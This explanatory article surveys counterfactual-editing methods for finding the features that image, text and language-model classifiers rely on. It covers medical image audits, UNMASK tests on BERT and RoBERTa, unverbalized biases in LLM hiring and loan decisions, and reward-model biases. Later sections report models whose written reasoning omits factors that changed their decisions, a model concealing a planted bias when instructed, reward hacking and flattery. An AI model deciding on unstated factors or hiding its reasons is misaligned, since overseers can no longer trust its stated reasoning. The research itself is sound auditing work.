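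Accuracy on balanced data also revealed a problem. The most biased heart classifier fell from 0.98 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, when pacemakers were no longer correlated with the diagnosis. Weng and colleagues point out that this drop can't identify the cause. If X-rays with pacemakers also tend to have text markers, the classifier could be using either one. Editing can separate the two, provided the pacemaker detector that steers the edit doesn't also rely on the text.

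### Where the words come from

| Approach | Who supplies the words | Access to the examined classifier | What it cannot name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert description (DeGrave and colleagues) | Two dermatologists, in free text | Gradients | Changes that the experts don't notice or can't describe |
| Counterfactual alignment | The labels of the other classifiers | Gradients | Anything without a classifier of its own |
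| Frequency tables (Hinns and Martens) | The segmentation model | Predicted labels | Regions outside its list, and properties of the whole image |
| Attribute scores (Goldwasser and Hooker) | The labels that come with the dataset | Gradients | Attributes nobody labelled |
| Caption edits (Prabhu and colleagues) | The captioning and language models | Scores | Changes that are hard to put into words |
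| Edits of a suspected feature (Weng and colleagues) | The examiner | Scores | Anything but the suspect |

The limits in the last column affect which features can be found. The segmentation model that Hinns and Martens used for most of their tests has 133 labels, and "watermark" isn't among them. To find the watermarks, they had to use a second model that accepts written prompts and type the word "watermark", so their table could show the planted feature only because they already had it in mind.

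A fixed list can also give a change the wrong name. In one of Goldwasser and Hooker's variants, the edit shortened the person's hair and the gender classifier's answer changed. The dataset has no label for hair length, so none of the scores for that face measures it. Across many faces, "wavy hair" ranks high for the same classifier, and Goldwasser and Hooker regard it as the closest available substitute for hair length. A reader who saw only the ranking might conclude that the classifier relies on curls and test the wrong feature.

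Free description lets a dermatologist record a new feature when they see one. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that dermatologists may still miss patterns peculiar to the classifiers because of human habits of perception, and that their images contain few examples of rare features such as adhesive patches. Captions are also unlikely to include a slight blur or a compression artefact, and the language model cannot change a feature that the caption omits.

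The approaches are most useful together. In the dermatology audit, for example, open description suggested colour balance, and a targeted edit then confirmed it.

### From older classifiers to newer ones

Most of these results describe old models. DeGrave and colleagues posted their audit in May 2023. DeepDerm reproduces a classifier from 2017, ModelDerm dates from 2018, and SIIM-ISIC comes from a 2020 competition. ResNet-50, which both Prabhu and colleagues and Hinns and Martens tested, dates from 2015. Weng and colleagues trained their own classifiers on deliberately skewed data, so their figures show that the test detects a planted reliance, not that any hospital's software has one. None of these percentages should be used to estimate how a product on sale in 2026 behaves.

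Newer audits have found the same kind of fault in newer models. In a classifier built on DINOv3, rail tracks could change the prediction from "passenger car" to "freight car". Another study from 2026 found that blue eyes counted towards "blond". In both cases, a person looked at the variants and named the feature.

*Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) introduces DeX, a method whose vocabulary of feature names varies from image to image. DeX examines classifiers that decide whether a photo is private. A vision-language model describes the photo, and a language model reduces the description to tags such as "woman" or "driver's license". DeX then edits the photo's embedding (the list of numbers that the classifier receives) rather than its pixels. It subtracts the direction that corresponds to a tag, or to a combination of up to three tags, and checks whether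 the classifier's answer changes from "private" to "public".

This method found at least one flip for 99.4% of the correctly classified private photos in one dataset, PrivacyAlert, and for 92% in another, VISPR. As a control, Baia and Cavallaro shifted each embedding in 200 random directions, which flipped 22% of photos in PrivacyAlert and 46% in VISPR, but usually with low confidence. Counting only flips with a confidence of at least 0.7 lowered the figures to 3% and 26%. On VISPR, a flip on its own is therefore weak evidence that the tag mattered. The method also produces no edited picture to inspect, and subtracting one concept weakens related ones. For example, removing "baby" also weakens "one year old".

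Grouping the successful tags by topic showed that nudity and intimate scenes dominated the reasons for "private" on PrivacyAlert, while the reasons on VISPR also included documents, phones and cars with visible number plates. Nudity is a good reason to call a photo private, so unlike snow, it isn't a spurious feature. But a classifier trained on PrivacyAlert may have learned few other reasons, and could fail to label a photo of a passport as private.

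DeX misses a feature when none of the extracted tags name it. For a photo of six people around a table, the description mentioned the people, but the extracted tags were the table, chairs, cups, a bottle, backpacks, conversation and studies. Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the presence of people was enough to make the classifier label the photo "private". DeX could not test this without a tag for people.

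## How is a suspected feature removed from a text?

Removing a suspected feature from a text is harder than removing one from an image, because the words that carry the feature usually carry meaning too. In a photo of a wolf, an image editor can replace the snow with grass without changing the wolf. But if an edit to a sentence swaps "always" for "never" and a classifier changes its answer, the classifier may be right to do so. Most of the effort in editing text therefore goes into removing the feature while keeping the correct answer the same.

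### What makes text different

Much of this work has been on natural language inference, the task behind the MNLI sentence pairs. In each pair, the first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, and the other two labels are "contradiction" and "neutral".

Text is discrete, so a search cannot shift "snow" slightly toward "grass" the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. It could nudge the word's embedding, but the result would almost never match a real word. The search therefore has to replace whole words, and the number of possible edits grows quickly with the number of words replaced. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are about 600,000 ways to replace one word of a 20-word sentence and about 170 billion ways to replace two.

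An advantage of text being discrete is that a reader can see every change, but a visible change can still be trivial. *SparCAssist* (Zhang, Setty and Anand, 2022) gives the example of a hypothetical classifier that labels "the movie was awesome" positive and "the movie is awesome" negative.

A single word can also change the correct label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses a sentence about an astronaut whose career followed a normal progression "once she was picked" by NASA. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events. In *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (Chan, Amini and El-Assady, 2023), a premise describes a man wearing only red pants, and the hypothesis describes him in a black shirt. The word "only" makes the pair a contradiction. Without it the pair would be neutral,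 but the model answered "neutral" even with the word present.

*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) offers a suitable test, under which a feature is spurious if changing it would not change whether the label applies. By this test, "only" is a valid feature of the pair about the man's clothes.

Some features are similarities between sentences rather than particular words. When a hypothesis largely repeats the premise, the label is usually "entailment", so a model can learn to answer "entailment" whenever the two sentences resemble each other. Chan and colleagues found a pair in which the premise describes a group with backpacks walking towards something, and the hypothesis adds that this thing "requires" a backpack. The model answered "entailment", although the premise doesn't support the addition.

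Word overlap between two sentences depends on many words, so deleting one, as LIME might, barely reduces it. An editor has to rewrite one of the sentences to share fewer words with the other while keeping the logical relation between them.

### From hand-written pairs to trained editors

People made the early collections of edited text by hand. Kaushik and colleagues paid crowd workers to revise film reviews and sentence pairs so that a different label applied, without making unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes and earned the worker $0.65. Gardner and colleagues had experts make similar edits for ten datasets, which took roughly one person-week per 1,000 examples.

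These edits change the correct label and keep the incidental wording, the opposite of replacing the snow behind a wolf. A model that keeps its old answer may be relying on the unchanged wording. One older network trained on the original film reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones. The second figure is close to guessing, but it doesn't show which wording was responsible.

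Passing such a test proves little, because nobody can write every sentence close to the original. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their pairs can reveal a model's errors near an example but can't confirm that it has none there. People also edit the same text differently; when two of Kaushik and colleagues' workers revised the same review, their changes overlapped by only about a quarter. *AutoCAD* (2022) warns that hand-written edits can introduce new spurious features, because editors tend to make the same few kinds of change.

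Substituting words automatically takes less work. HotFlip uses the classifier's gradient to estimate which replacement word would push the answer furthest towards another label. Zhang and colleagues built it into a tool that replaces up to five words, one at a time, until the answer changes. The tool considers only words that a separate model has marked as reasons for the answer. A person then judges whether each edit should have changed the answer. Replacing "love" with "hate" in "I love this movie" should change it, but replacing "movie" with "film" shouldn't.

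A language model can be trained to rewrite whole phrases. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained one to fill gaps in a text to match a given label. MiCE uses gradients to find the words that matter most to the classifier, blanks them out and fills the gaps to match the opposite label. It then searches for the smallest share of blanked words that still flips the classifier's prediction. This took about 15 seconds per film review and flipped the prediction for all 5,000 reviews in the test.

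One of those reviews was full of praise and ended with the rating 7/10. MiCE changed only the rating, to 4/10, and the classifier's prediction became "negative". Ross and colleagues examined 902 reviews that MiCE had flipped with very small edits. Ratings were among the words it replaced most often relative to how common they were, so the effect wasn't limited to one review. A rating is reasonable evidence of what a reviewer thought, and Kaushik and colleagues' workers often changed ratings too. The classifier's fault is that it can give the rating more weight than everything else in the review.

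In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) gave the user more control over the edit. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences to make a requested kind of change, such as a negation or a deletion, at a chosen place. For one neutral pair, about a woman and a window, a classifier switched to "contradiction" when the hypothesis was that the woman "isn't" looking out, but not when the wording was "is not".

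This difference disappeared when they negated the hypotheses of 895 neutral pairs. Both forms changed the answer to "contradiction" about 43% of the time. Replacing a word such as "the" or "a" with "no" did so 92.8% of the time. Some of the negated hypotheses do contradict their premises, so the 92.8% isn't an error rate.

Polyjuice also showed how word scores can mislead. A classifier was 98.2% confident that two questions about helping a depressed friend were duplicates. An attribution method gave "friend" little weight, but replacing it with "woman" in one question changed the classifier's answer. Wu and colleagues showed 13 graduate students such scores and let them try their own edits, then asked them to predict the classifier's answers to surprising variants like this one. The students were wrong about 45% of the time.

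Polyjuice doesn't control whether an edit changes the correct label, so people still have to label its output (*AutoCAD*). *TIGTEC* (2023) adds that Polyjuice needs to train on pairs of original and edited texts, which many tasks lack.

### How UNMASK finds a pattern and removes it

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, uses newer language models both to suggest features and to edit them out. Every suspected feature is a line of code that returns true or false for any text. One, for example, returns true if the premise contains "always", "all" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never", "none" or "no". The same line of code can count the pattern in a dataset and confirm that an edit has removed it.

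For MNLI, the procedure had six steps:

1. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, read 5,000 sentence pairs in batches of 40 and proposed up to five patterns per batch, each with its code. It did not see the labels. This produced 625 candidates.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each line of code matched its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After the removal of failures and near-duplicates, 172 patterns remained.
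3. A program tested whether each pattern went with a particular label, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. The association had to be significant, after a correction for the number of patterns tried, in 70% of the pairs and again in the other 30%. The program dropped patterns that were nearly universal for their label or that barely predicted it, then kept the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.
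4. The program looked at pairs that contained a pattern but had a different correct label from the one the pattern suggests. A pattern went forward if the model gave the suggested label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label.
6. The program compared the model's probabilities for the original and rewritten pairs.

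All ten patterns passed the fourth step for both BERT and RoBERTa, so any difference between the two models in the final verdicts comes from the edits.

In the fifth step, GPT-4o rewrites the pair, given its correct label, the patterns to remove and a list of other patterns that it must not introduce. Its instructions forbid simply replacing a pattern with a synonym that the code doesn't list. The code then checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the correct label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback and its earlier attempts, up to a fixed limit. Ravuru and Srivastava chose models from different developers so that Qwen3-32B would be less likely to favour GPT-4o's output.

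For each accepted variant x′ of an original x, the effect is

Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x),

where y is the suspect label, the one that goes with the pattern in the data. Suppose BERT gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.96 on the original and 0.88 on the variant. Δp is then −0.08, a fall of 8 percentage points. UNMASK counts a model as relying on the pattern if three conditions hold:

- the average Δp is below −0.03;
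- a paired t-test, which compares the average with its variation between pairs, gives a p-value below 0.01;
- the change is in the expected direction, so that removing the pattern lowers the probability of the suspect label.

The first condition already guarantees the third, but Ravuru and Srivastava list it separately and set aside any pattern whose removal raises the probability.

UNMASK works on a black-box model because it needs only output probabilities from the model. It also needs labelled data similar to the model's training data. A full run on MNLI cost about $9.54 in fees for the two language models.

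### The temples of Nepal

One of the paper's examples shows what an edit does. In the premise, both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, but all the stone towers of a certain style are Hindu and all the white domes are Buddhist. In the hypothesis, "neither" kind of temple may be a pagoda, because "no one knows" the style. The correct label is "contradiction".

Five of the ten tests return true for this pair. One of them detects more than two shared words, which suggests "entailment". The other four suggest "contradiction":

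- The premise contains "all" and the hypothesis contains "no".
- One sentence has a positive absolute word and the other a negative one. The same two words satisfy this broader test.
- The premise contains "are" and the hypothesis contains "no".
- The hypothesis contains a word from a list of 21 negations, again "no".

GPT-4o removed both uses of "all" from the premise. It also rewrote the hypothesis, in which the temples now "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". All four of these tests return false for the new pair, though the premise and hypothesis still share more than two words. Pagoda temples are still possible under the premise but not under the hypothesis, so the label is still "contradiction", and the edit passed on the first attempt.

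However, the new hypothesis is as negative as the old one. The edit replaced "neither" with "cannot" and "no one knows" with "unknown". The list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot", so the code finds no negation. The edit arguably breaks the rule against unlisted synonyms, but neither the code nor the label check can detect that.

If BERT responds to negation in general, its probability for "contradiction" might hardly fall on this pair, and the pair would then count as evidence that BERT doesn't rely on negation. If the probability did fall, it would be unclear which of the four patterns caused the drop.

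### What the edits confirmed

Ravuru and Srivastava chose BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019, because earlier research had established some of their shortcuts. The results are therefore useful for checking the method, but they provide little evidence about current language models. The table gives the verdicts, which were the same in all three training runs of each model. The changes appear to be BERT's, because RoBERTa's probabilities moved by less than 3 points for the patterns that only BERT relies on.

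| Pattern | Suspect label | Odds ratio | Average change (points) | Pairs tested | Reliance confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |
| Positive absolute in one sentence, negative in the other | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
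| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise; "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
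| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Any of 21 negations in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |

(The paper's introduction gives the odds ratio of 2.86 for the word "never", but in the detailed results it belongs to the whole list of negations.)

The strength of a correlation is a poor guide to how much the model relies on it. The three measures of shared words have some of the lowest odds ratios in the table but the three largest effects on the model.

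These three patterns are also among the most common. More than two shared words appear in 88.5% of entailment pairs, while the pattern at the top of the table appears in only 1% of contradictions. A rare pattern can have a high odds ratio but give a model few examples to learn from.

Ravuru and Srivastava cite the top row as proof that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee reliance. The claim is right, but this row is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that BERT does rely on. The pattern failed only the significance test, which used just 27 pairs. A test with that many pairs would detect an effect of this size about a third of the time at the usual threshold of 0.05, and less often at UNMASK's 0.01.

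The test statistics for one of BERT's training runs show that the fall for this pattern, relative to its variation between pairs, was slightly larger than the fall for the list of negations (0.32 standard deviations against 0.28). The list passed the test because it had 421 pairs. Nearly every pair that fits the top row also fits the second row, on which BERT's reliance was confirmed. It is safer to conclude that the test couldn't determine whether either model uses the pattern.

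The comparison between the two models is better evidence. They shared the same training data and the same edited pairs, so neither the correlation nor the quality of the edits can explain a difference between them. When the edits removed "no" or "none" from hypotheses whose premises contained a word such as "is", BERT's probability for "contradiction" fell clearly (p = 0.0025 in one run), while RoBERTa's hardly moved (p = 0.91).

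### When no feature passes

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on BERT models that judge whether a film review is positive or negative. The patterns were lists of words such as "terrible" and "superb", with average odds ratios of about 5. They had enough examples to test five patterns on a set of short excerpts and eight on full reviews. None passed, and the average changes were only −0.26 points on the excerpts and −0.67 points on the full reviews.

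They expected this, because such words express the opinion that the model is supposed to detect. The test shows that BERT can do without these particular words when other words make the sentiment clear. It doesn't show that BERT ignores the word "terrible", because the edit has to keep a negative review negative, so the rest of the review, or the new wording, still conveys the opinion. The result also rests on a single training run for each dataset.

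None of the ten top-scoring patterns for full reviews involves a numerical rating, although MiCE found that a classifier trained on the same collection relied heavily on ratings. That was a different model, so BERT may not do the same. Still, a rating such as "7/10" is easy to express in code, and UNMASK can't test a pattern that doesn't reach its final ten.

The result was the opposite on a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, where all ten patterns passed for both models. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 43.0 points in one run, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 66.8. Mentioning religion is not a valid reason to call a comment toxic, but an insult often is, just as "terrible" is a valid sign of a bad review. The largest effect in the study may therefore not involve a spurious feature.

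### How far to trust the edits

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, 50 to sentence pairs and 50 to online comments. The correct label was unchanged in 94, and the edit had removed the pattern in 98. The label errors were mostly in the sentence pairs, where 5 of the 50 edits had narrowed or softened the meaning, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely".

An error rate of 10% matters when the effects are this small. If the edit changed the correct label for one pair in ten, and the model correctly lowered its probability for "contradiction" by 80 points on those pairs, the average would fall by 8 points even if the model didn't rely on the pattern. That is as large as the whole effect measured for the list of negations. The actual errors were subtler than this. RoBERTa's results also count against label changes as the explanation for the three patterns that only BERT relies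 on, since such changes should have affected RoBERTa's predictions too. Label changes could still explain the effects of patterns that influenced both models, particularly as UNMASK has no baseline edit that rewords a pair but keeps the pattern.

Removing shared words is probably the most disruptive edit. Two sentences can easily share "the", "is" and "in", so reducing the overlap to two words may mean rewriting most of the hypothesis. Some of the 15-point fall could be because paraphrases are harder to recognise.

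### What code can't express

UNMASK can find only features that a line of code can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among the features it misses. If a model treated a sarcastic tone as a sign of toxicity, UNMASK would miss this, because no short true-or-false test identifies sarcasm.

The choice of language model also affects which patterns are found. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, they again found word overlap, negation and length, but the final ten patterns left out two of those that combine a word in the premise with a word in the hypothesis.

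A test can also group words that the model treats differently. One test checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 negations, including "no" and "none". RoBERTa relied on the list as a whole, but not on "no" and "none" when the premise contained a word such as "is". It may respond mainly to other words on the list, but we can't tell which from the list's average.

A similar problem arises when a text contains several of the ten patterns. GPT-4o tries to remove them all, and UNMASK attributes the full change in probability to each pattern that is gone. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe Δp as an upper bound on what any one pattern contributes. Leftover negation, as in the temple example, can instead make the measured effect too small.

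Joint removal matters most for the online comments. If a comment mentions a religion and contains the word "idiot", the same edit removes both, so part of the 43.0 points attributed to religious words may be due to the insult. Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter test on these comments, in which each edit removed one pattern and kept the others. Nine of the ten patterns still passed for BERT. Interjections failed, although removing them had appeared to lower the probability by 24.3 points when other patterns were removed too.

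## What have edited prompts and answers shown about language models and reward models?

BERT and RoBERTa return only a probability for each label. Newer language models usually write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Editing a prompt can therefore show both whether a feature changes the model's decision and whether the model gives that feature as a reason.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a loan officer, evaluated two applications that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and approved the other, without citing religion in its reasoning for either. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and a minor one in the other.

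One pair of prompts that differ in a single feature proves little, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore compare hundreds or thousands of pairs. They look for "unverbalized biases", features that systematically shift a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. The procedure needs only the model's written answers, so it works on a black-box model.

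### From 30 inputs to a list of concepts

The search starts from a collection of inputs, such as 2,500 loan applications. A program sorts them into ten groups of similar texts and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model reads these 30 inputs, without the tested model's answers, and proposes concepts that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. The later statistical tests use between 766 and 2,500 inputs, so a coincidence among the first 30 can't produce a finding by itself.

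For each concept, o3 also writes one instruction for adding it to a text and one for removing it. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, follows these instructions to turn every input into a pair of variants. In one pair for gender, the same résumé belongs to Allen Kelly (he/him) in one variant and Allison Kelly (she/her) in the other.

Another model, GPT-5.2, then inspects up to 100 pairs for each concept. The concept is kept only if at least 75% of those pairs change little else that could affect the decision. This check removed 235 of 556 concepts across three tasks. Résumé length failed because the shortened résumés lost accomplishments as well as words, so a preference for the longer ones could have been reasonable. Age also failed, because the edits that made applicants look older also gave them more experience. Concepts that fail this check are not tested, even if the model being studied relies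 on them.

The model under test also answers the unedited inputs. If it cites a concept as a reason in more than 30% of those answers, the procedure drops the concept, because the model already discloses it.

### Counting the decisions that differ

The remaining concepts are tested with McNemar's test, a 1947 method for comparing paired yes-or-no outcomes. As an example with invented counts, suppose the two loan applications in each of 2,500 pairs differ only in whether the applicant belongs to a minority religion, and the decisions come out as follows.

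| Decisions on the two variants | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Approved only with the minority religion | 224 |
| Approved only without it | 131 |
| Same decision on both | 2,145 |

The effect size is the difference between the two approval rates, (224 − 131)/2,500 = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. To judge whether chance could explain it, the test ignores the 2,145 pairs with matching decisions. If religion had no effect, each of the other 355 pairs would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. Writing b and c for the two counts, the statistic is

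(b − c)²/(b + c) = (224 − 131)²/(224 + 131) = 93²/355 ≈ 24.4.

Its square root, 4.9, is how many standard deviations this split is from an even one. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven in fewer than one in a million tests. Arcuschin and colleagues report the same effect size for religion in Claude's loan decisions, with a p-value of 0.0000009, so the real counts may have been similar.

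Testing many concepts raises the risk of a false positive. At the usual threshold of 0.05, testing 50 concepts that have no effect would produce two or three false positives on average. The procedure therefore uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of concepts tested. With 50 concepts, the p-value for each one must be below 0.001.

Testing every concept on every input would be expensive, so testing starts with about 200 inputs and roughly doubles the number at each stage. A test can end early for two reasons. The first is that the evidence is already overwhelming. If a concept must be 3.3 standard deviations from an even split after all the inputs, it must be 3.3/√t away at an earlier stage, where t is the share of inputs used so far. After a quarter of the inputs, the threshold is 6.6. The second is that the concept's simulated chance of reaching significance is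 below 1%. Together the rules saved about a third of the cost, which came to $5,043 for seven models and three tasks.

### What counts as mentioning a concept

At each stage, GPT-5-mini reads the model's reasoning for the pairs that got different decisions. The procedure drops a concept if the reasoning cites it as a factor in more than 30% of cases. Repeating the applicant's religion in a summary of the application doesn't count, but calling it irrelevant to the decision does. GPT-5-mini agreed with two human annotators' joint verdict on 84 of 100 answers. The exact threshold matters little, because the models cited most concepts either very rarely or more than half the time.

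Random variation in the answers is a more serious problem for this check. Arcuschin and colleagues sampled one answer per variant with some randomness, so two runs on an identical application could have disagreed. This doesn't bias McNemar's test, since random disagreements should be equally common in both directions. But many of the differing decisions may have nothing to do with the concept, in which case we shouldn't expect the model to cite it.

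In the invented example, suppose that chance produced the 131 pairs that went against the minority religion. Chance would probably have produced about as many in the other direction, so religion would have changed only about 93 of the 355 differing decisions. The paper reports that Claude's reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the answers where the decision differed, which would be 44 of the 355 in this example. If all 44 were among the 93 decisions that religion changed, the model cited religion in nearly half of them. A low rate of mention therefore doesn't show that the reasoning usually omits a factor that changed the decision.

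### Hiring, loans and admissions

The seven models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). All date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer models. Each model decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans or admit students. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of positive decisions for each concept that passed every check.

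| Task | What the decisions favoured | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Names and other signs of being Black | 5 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Fluency in Spanish | 1 (QwQ-32B) | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Flawless English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 (Claude Sonnet 4) | 3.7 |
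| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The procedure reported 52 effects, averaging 3.4 points, but these cover fewer distinct concepts because o3 often proposed several versions of the same one. Gender in hiring, for example, appears in six versions, some of which change the pronouns and others the first name.

Every effect of gender, ethnicity or religion favoured women or minority groups. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for the opposite bias, but they have no direct evidence for this. All the résumés were for the same software engineering job, so the preference for women might not hold in other occupations.

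Earlier researchers had found the gender and race effects in the same hiring data by choosing those features themselves. A list limited to demographic features would have missed Spanish, flawless English and formal tone. But o3's instructions include paying special attention to protected attributes, so it did not propose gender and race entirely on its own.

The three newer findings should be read with some caution. In the paper's example for formal tone, a man asks for a loan to pay for a holiday. The casual version mentions relaxing and having a great time, while the formal one mentions a holiday with his family. Gemma 3 27B approved only the formal version, and the mention of his family may have contributed. In a follow-up test on 200 résumés, Spanish had effects of 3.5 to 5.0 points in four models, while the effects of French and German were mostly close to zero. This suggests that the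 models respond to an association with Hispanic applicants rather than to language skills in general. However, Mandarin had an effect of 5.5 points in one model, and none of the four languages passed the full procedure.

The paper also gives a 95% confidence interval for each effect, and 17 of the 52 intervals include zero. That is surprising for effects that passed such a strict test. It probably happens because the formula is designed for two independent samples and ignores the pairing. For the invented split, an interval that uses the pairing excludes zero, running from about 2.2 to 5.2 points.

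### Large effects that the models disclose

The features that affected decisions most are not in the table. In one hiring test, living near the job raised acceptance by 20.0 points and showing a willingness to learn raised it by 18.0, but the procedure excluded both because the models' reasoning always cited them. Fluent English had an effect of 21.5 points in hiring, and the reasoning cited it in 79% of answers. Its effect on loan decisions was much smaller, and the models rarely mentioned it there.

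Excluding concepts that a model already cites in its reasoning can make the model look less biased than it is. Grok 4.1 Fast has no entry for admissions, but 87% of the concepts for that task were excluded before testing for this reason. One was whether the applicant seemed to belong to a racial minority. Grok's reasoning cited this in 67.5% of answers to unedited applications, sometimes as an advantage, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. Grok's decisions may depend on race as much as GPT-4.1's do, but readers at least have a chance to notice this in Grok's reasoning.

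A model can also leave out a reason because its instructions tell it to. In a separate test, posing as a Republican raised GPT-3.5's rate of agreement on political questions by 19.4 points, and its reasoning mentioned the role in 18% of cases. When it was also told to conceal the role, its reasoning never mentioned it, and the effect was 23.4 points.

### Biases planted as a check

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the procedure by instructing Gemma 3 27B to be biased in its loan decisions. They chose 20 concepts and planted one bias in favor of each and one against it. In the secret version, they told the model always to approve or reject according to the concept and never to mention it. The procedure found 34 of these 40 biases and identified the direction of all 34 correctly. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini wrongly judged that Gemma's reasoning had cited the concept. In the open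 version, the model had to state its preference, and the procedure correctly excluded all 40 biases.

The planted rules were absolute, so this check shows little about effects of three or four points. The paper calculates that with 1,600 pairs, a threshold of 0.001 and a fifth of the decisions differing, an effect must be about 4.6 points for the test to have an 80% chance of finding it. The test must therefore have missed many effects of the average size reported, and those it found probably look somewhat larger than they are. When the researchers repeated the loan test five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found the preference for women every time but the preference for ethnic minorities only twice, so a concept's absence from a single run is weak evidence that the model ignores it.

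### Why "bias" carries no verdict

Arcuschin and colleagues use the word "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions that an input feature causes, whether or not the shift is unfair. Their test measures only whether a model relies on a feature. In a run on Gemma 2 9B, an older model, the test flagged only a lower ratio of loan size to income, which is a sound reason to approve a loan. The effect was 3.7 points, the same size as the effect of religion on Claude's decisions.

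Whether other features are spurious depends on the task. Flawless English may matter for a job that involves writing, but it is weak evidence of whether someone can repay $3,064. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to whoever uses the results and describe each finding as a candidate for further audit.

### Editing the answer instead of the question

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score. Developers use these scores to train a language model, so a feature that raises the score without improving the answer can spread to everything that model writes. Researchers call this reward hacking. To find such features, an examiner edits the answer, keeps the question the same and compares the scores.

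The scores also give a probability that the reward model prefers one answer to another. For answers that score s₁ and s₂, the usual formula for the probability of preferring the first is 1/(1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)). If a flattering answer scores 1.5 and a plain one scores 0.5, the probability of preferring the flattering answer is 0.73.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, chose five unwanted features in advance:

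- length, meaning extra words that add nothing;
- structure, such as turning prose into a list;
- jargon;
- flattery, or excessive agreement with the user;
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

Each feature was tested with 100 questions. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing language models. The flattery questions each expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, so that an answer could agree with it. Most of the vagueness questions came from researchers asking about language technology, because such questions call for detail. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. Three people also chose between the two versions, and the majority choice was taken as the human preference.

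The researchers tested four reward models based on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, all trained on the same human preference data. They report skew, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the version with the feature higher, and miscalibration, the share in which its choice differs from the human majority's.

The reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% for the models and 20.9% for people. Miscalibration exceeded 50% for both jargon and vagueness, and averaged 39.4% across the five features.

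The results for structure show why the human votes are necessary. The reward models scored the structured version higher 89.5% of the time, the strongest skew reported, but people preferred it about as often, and miscalibration was only about 15%. The reward models clearly rely on structure, but these results give little reason to call it spurious.

Similar overall rates can also hide disagreement about individual answers. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, yet they disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs (their miscalibration). Two judges choosing at random would disagree on 50%, so the reward models did only a little better than chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three general language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to choose between the answers. These models preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85%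 of pairs, while people preferred it in about half.

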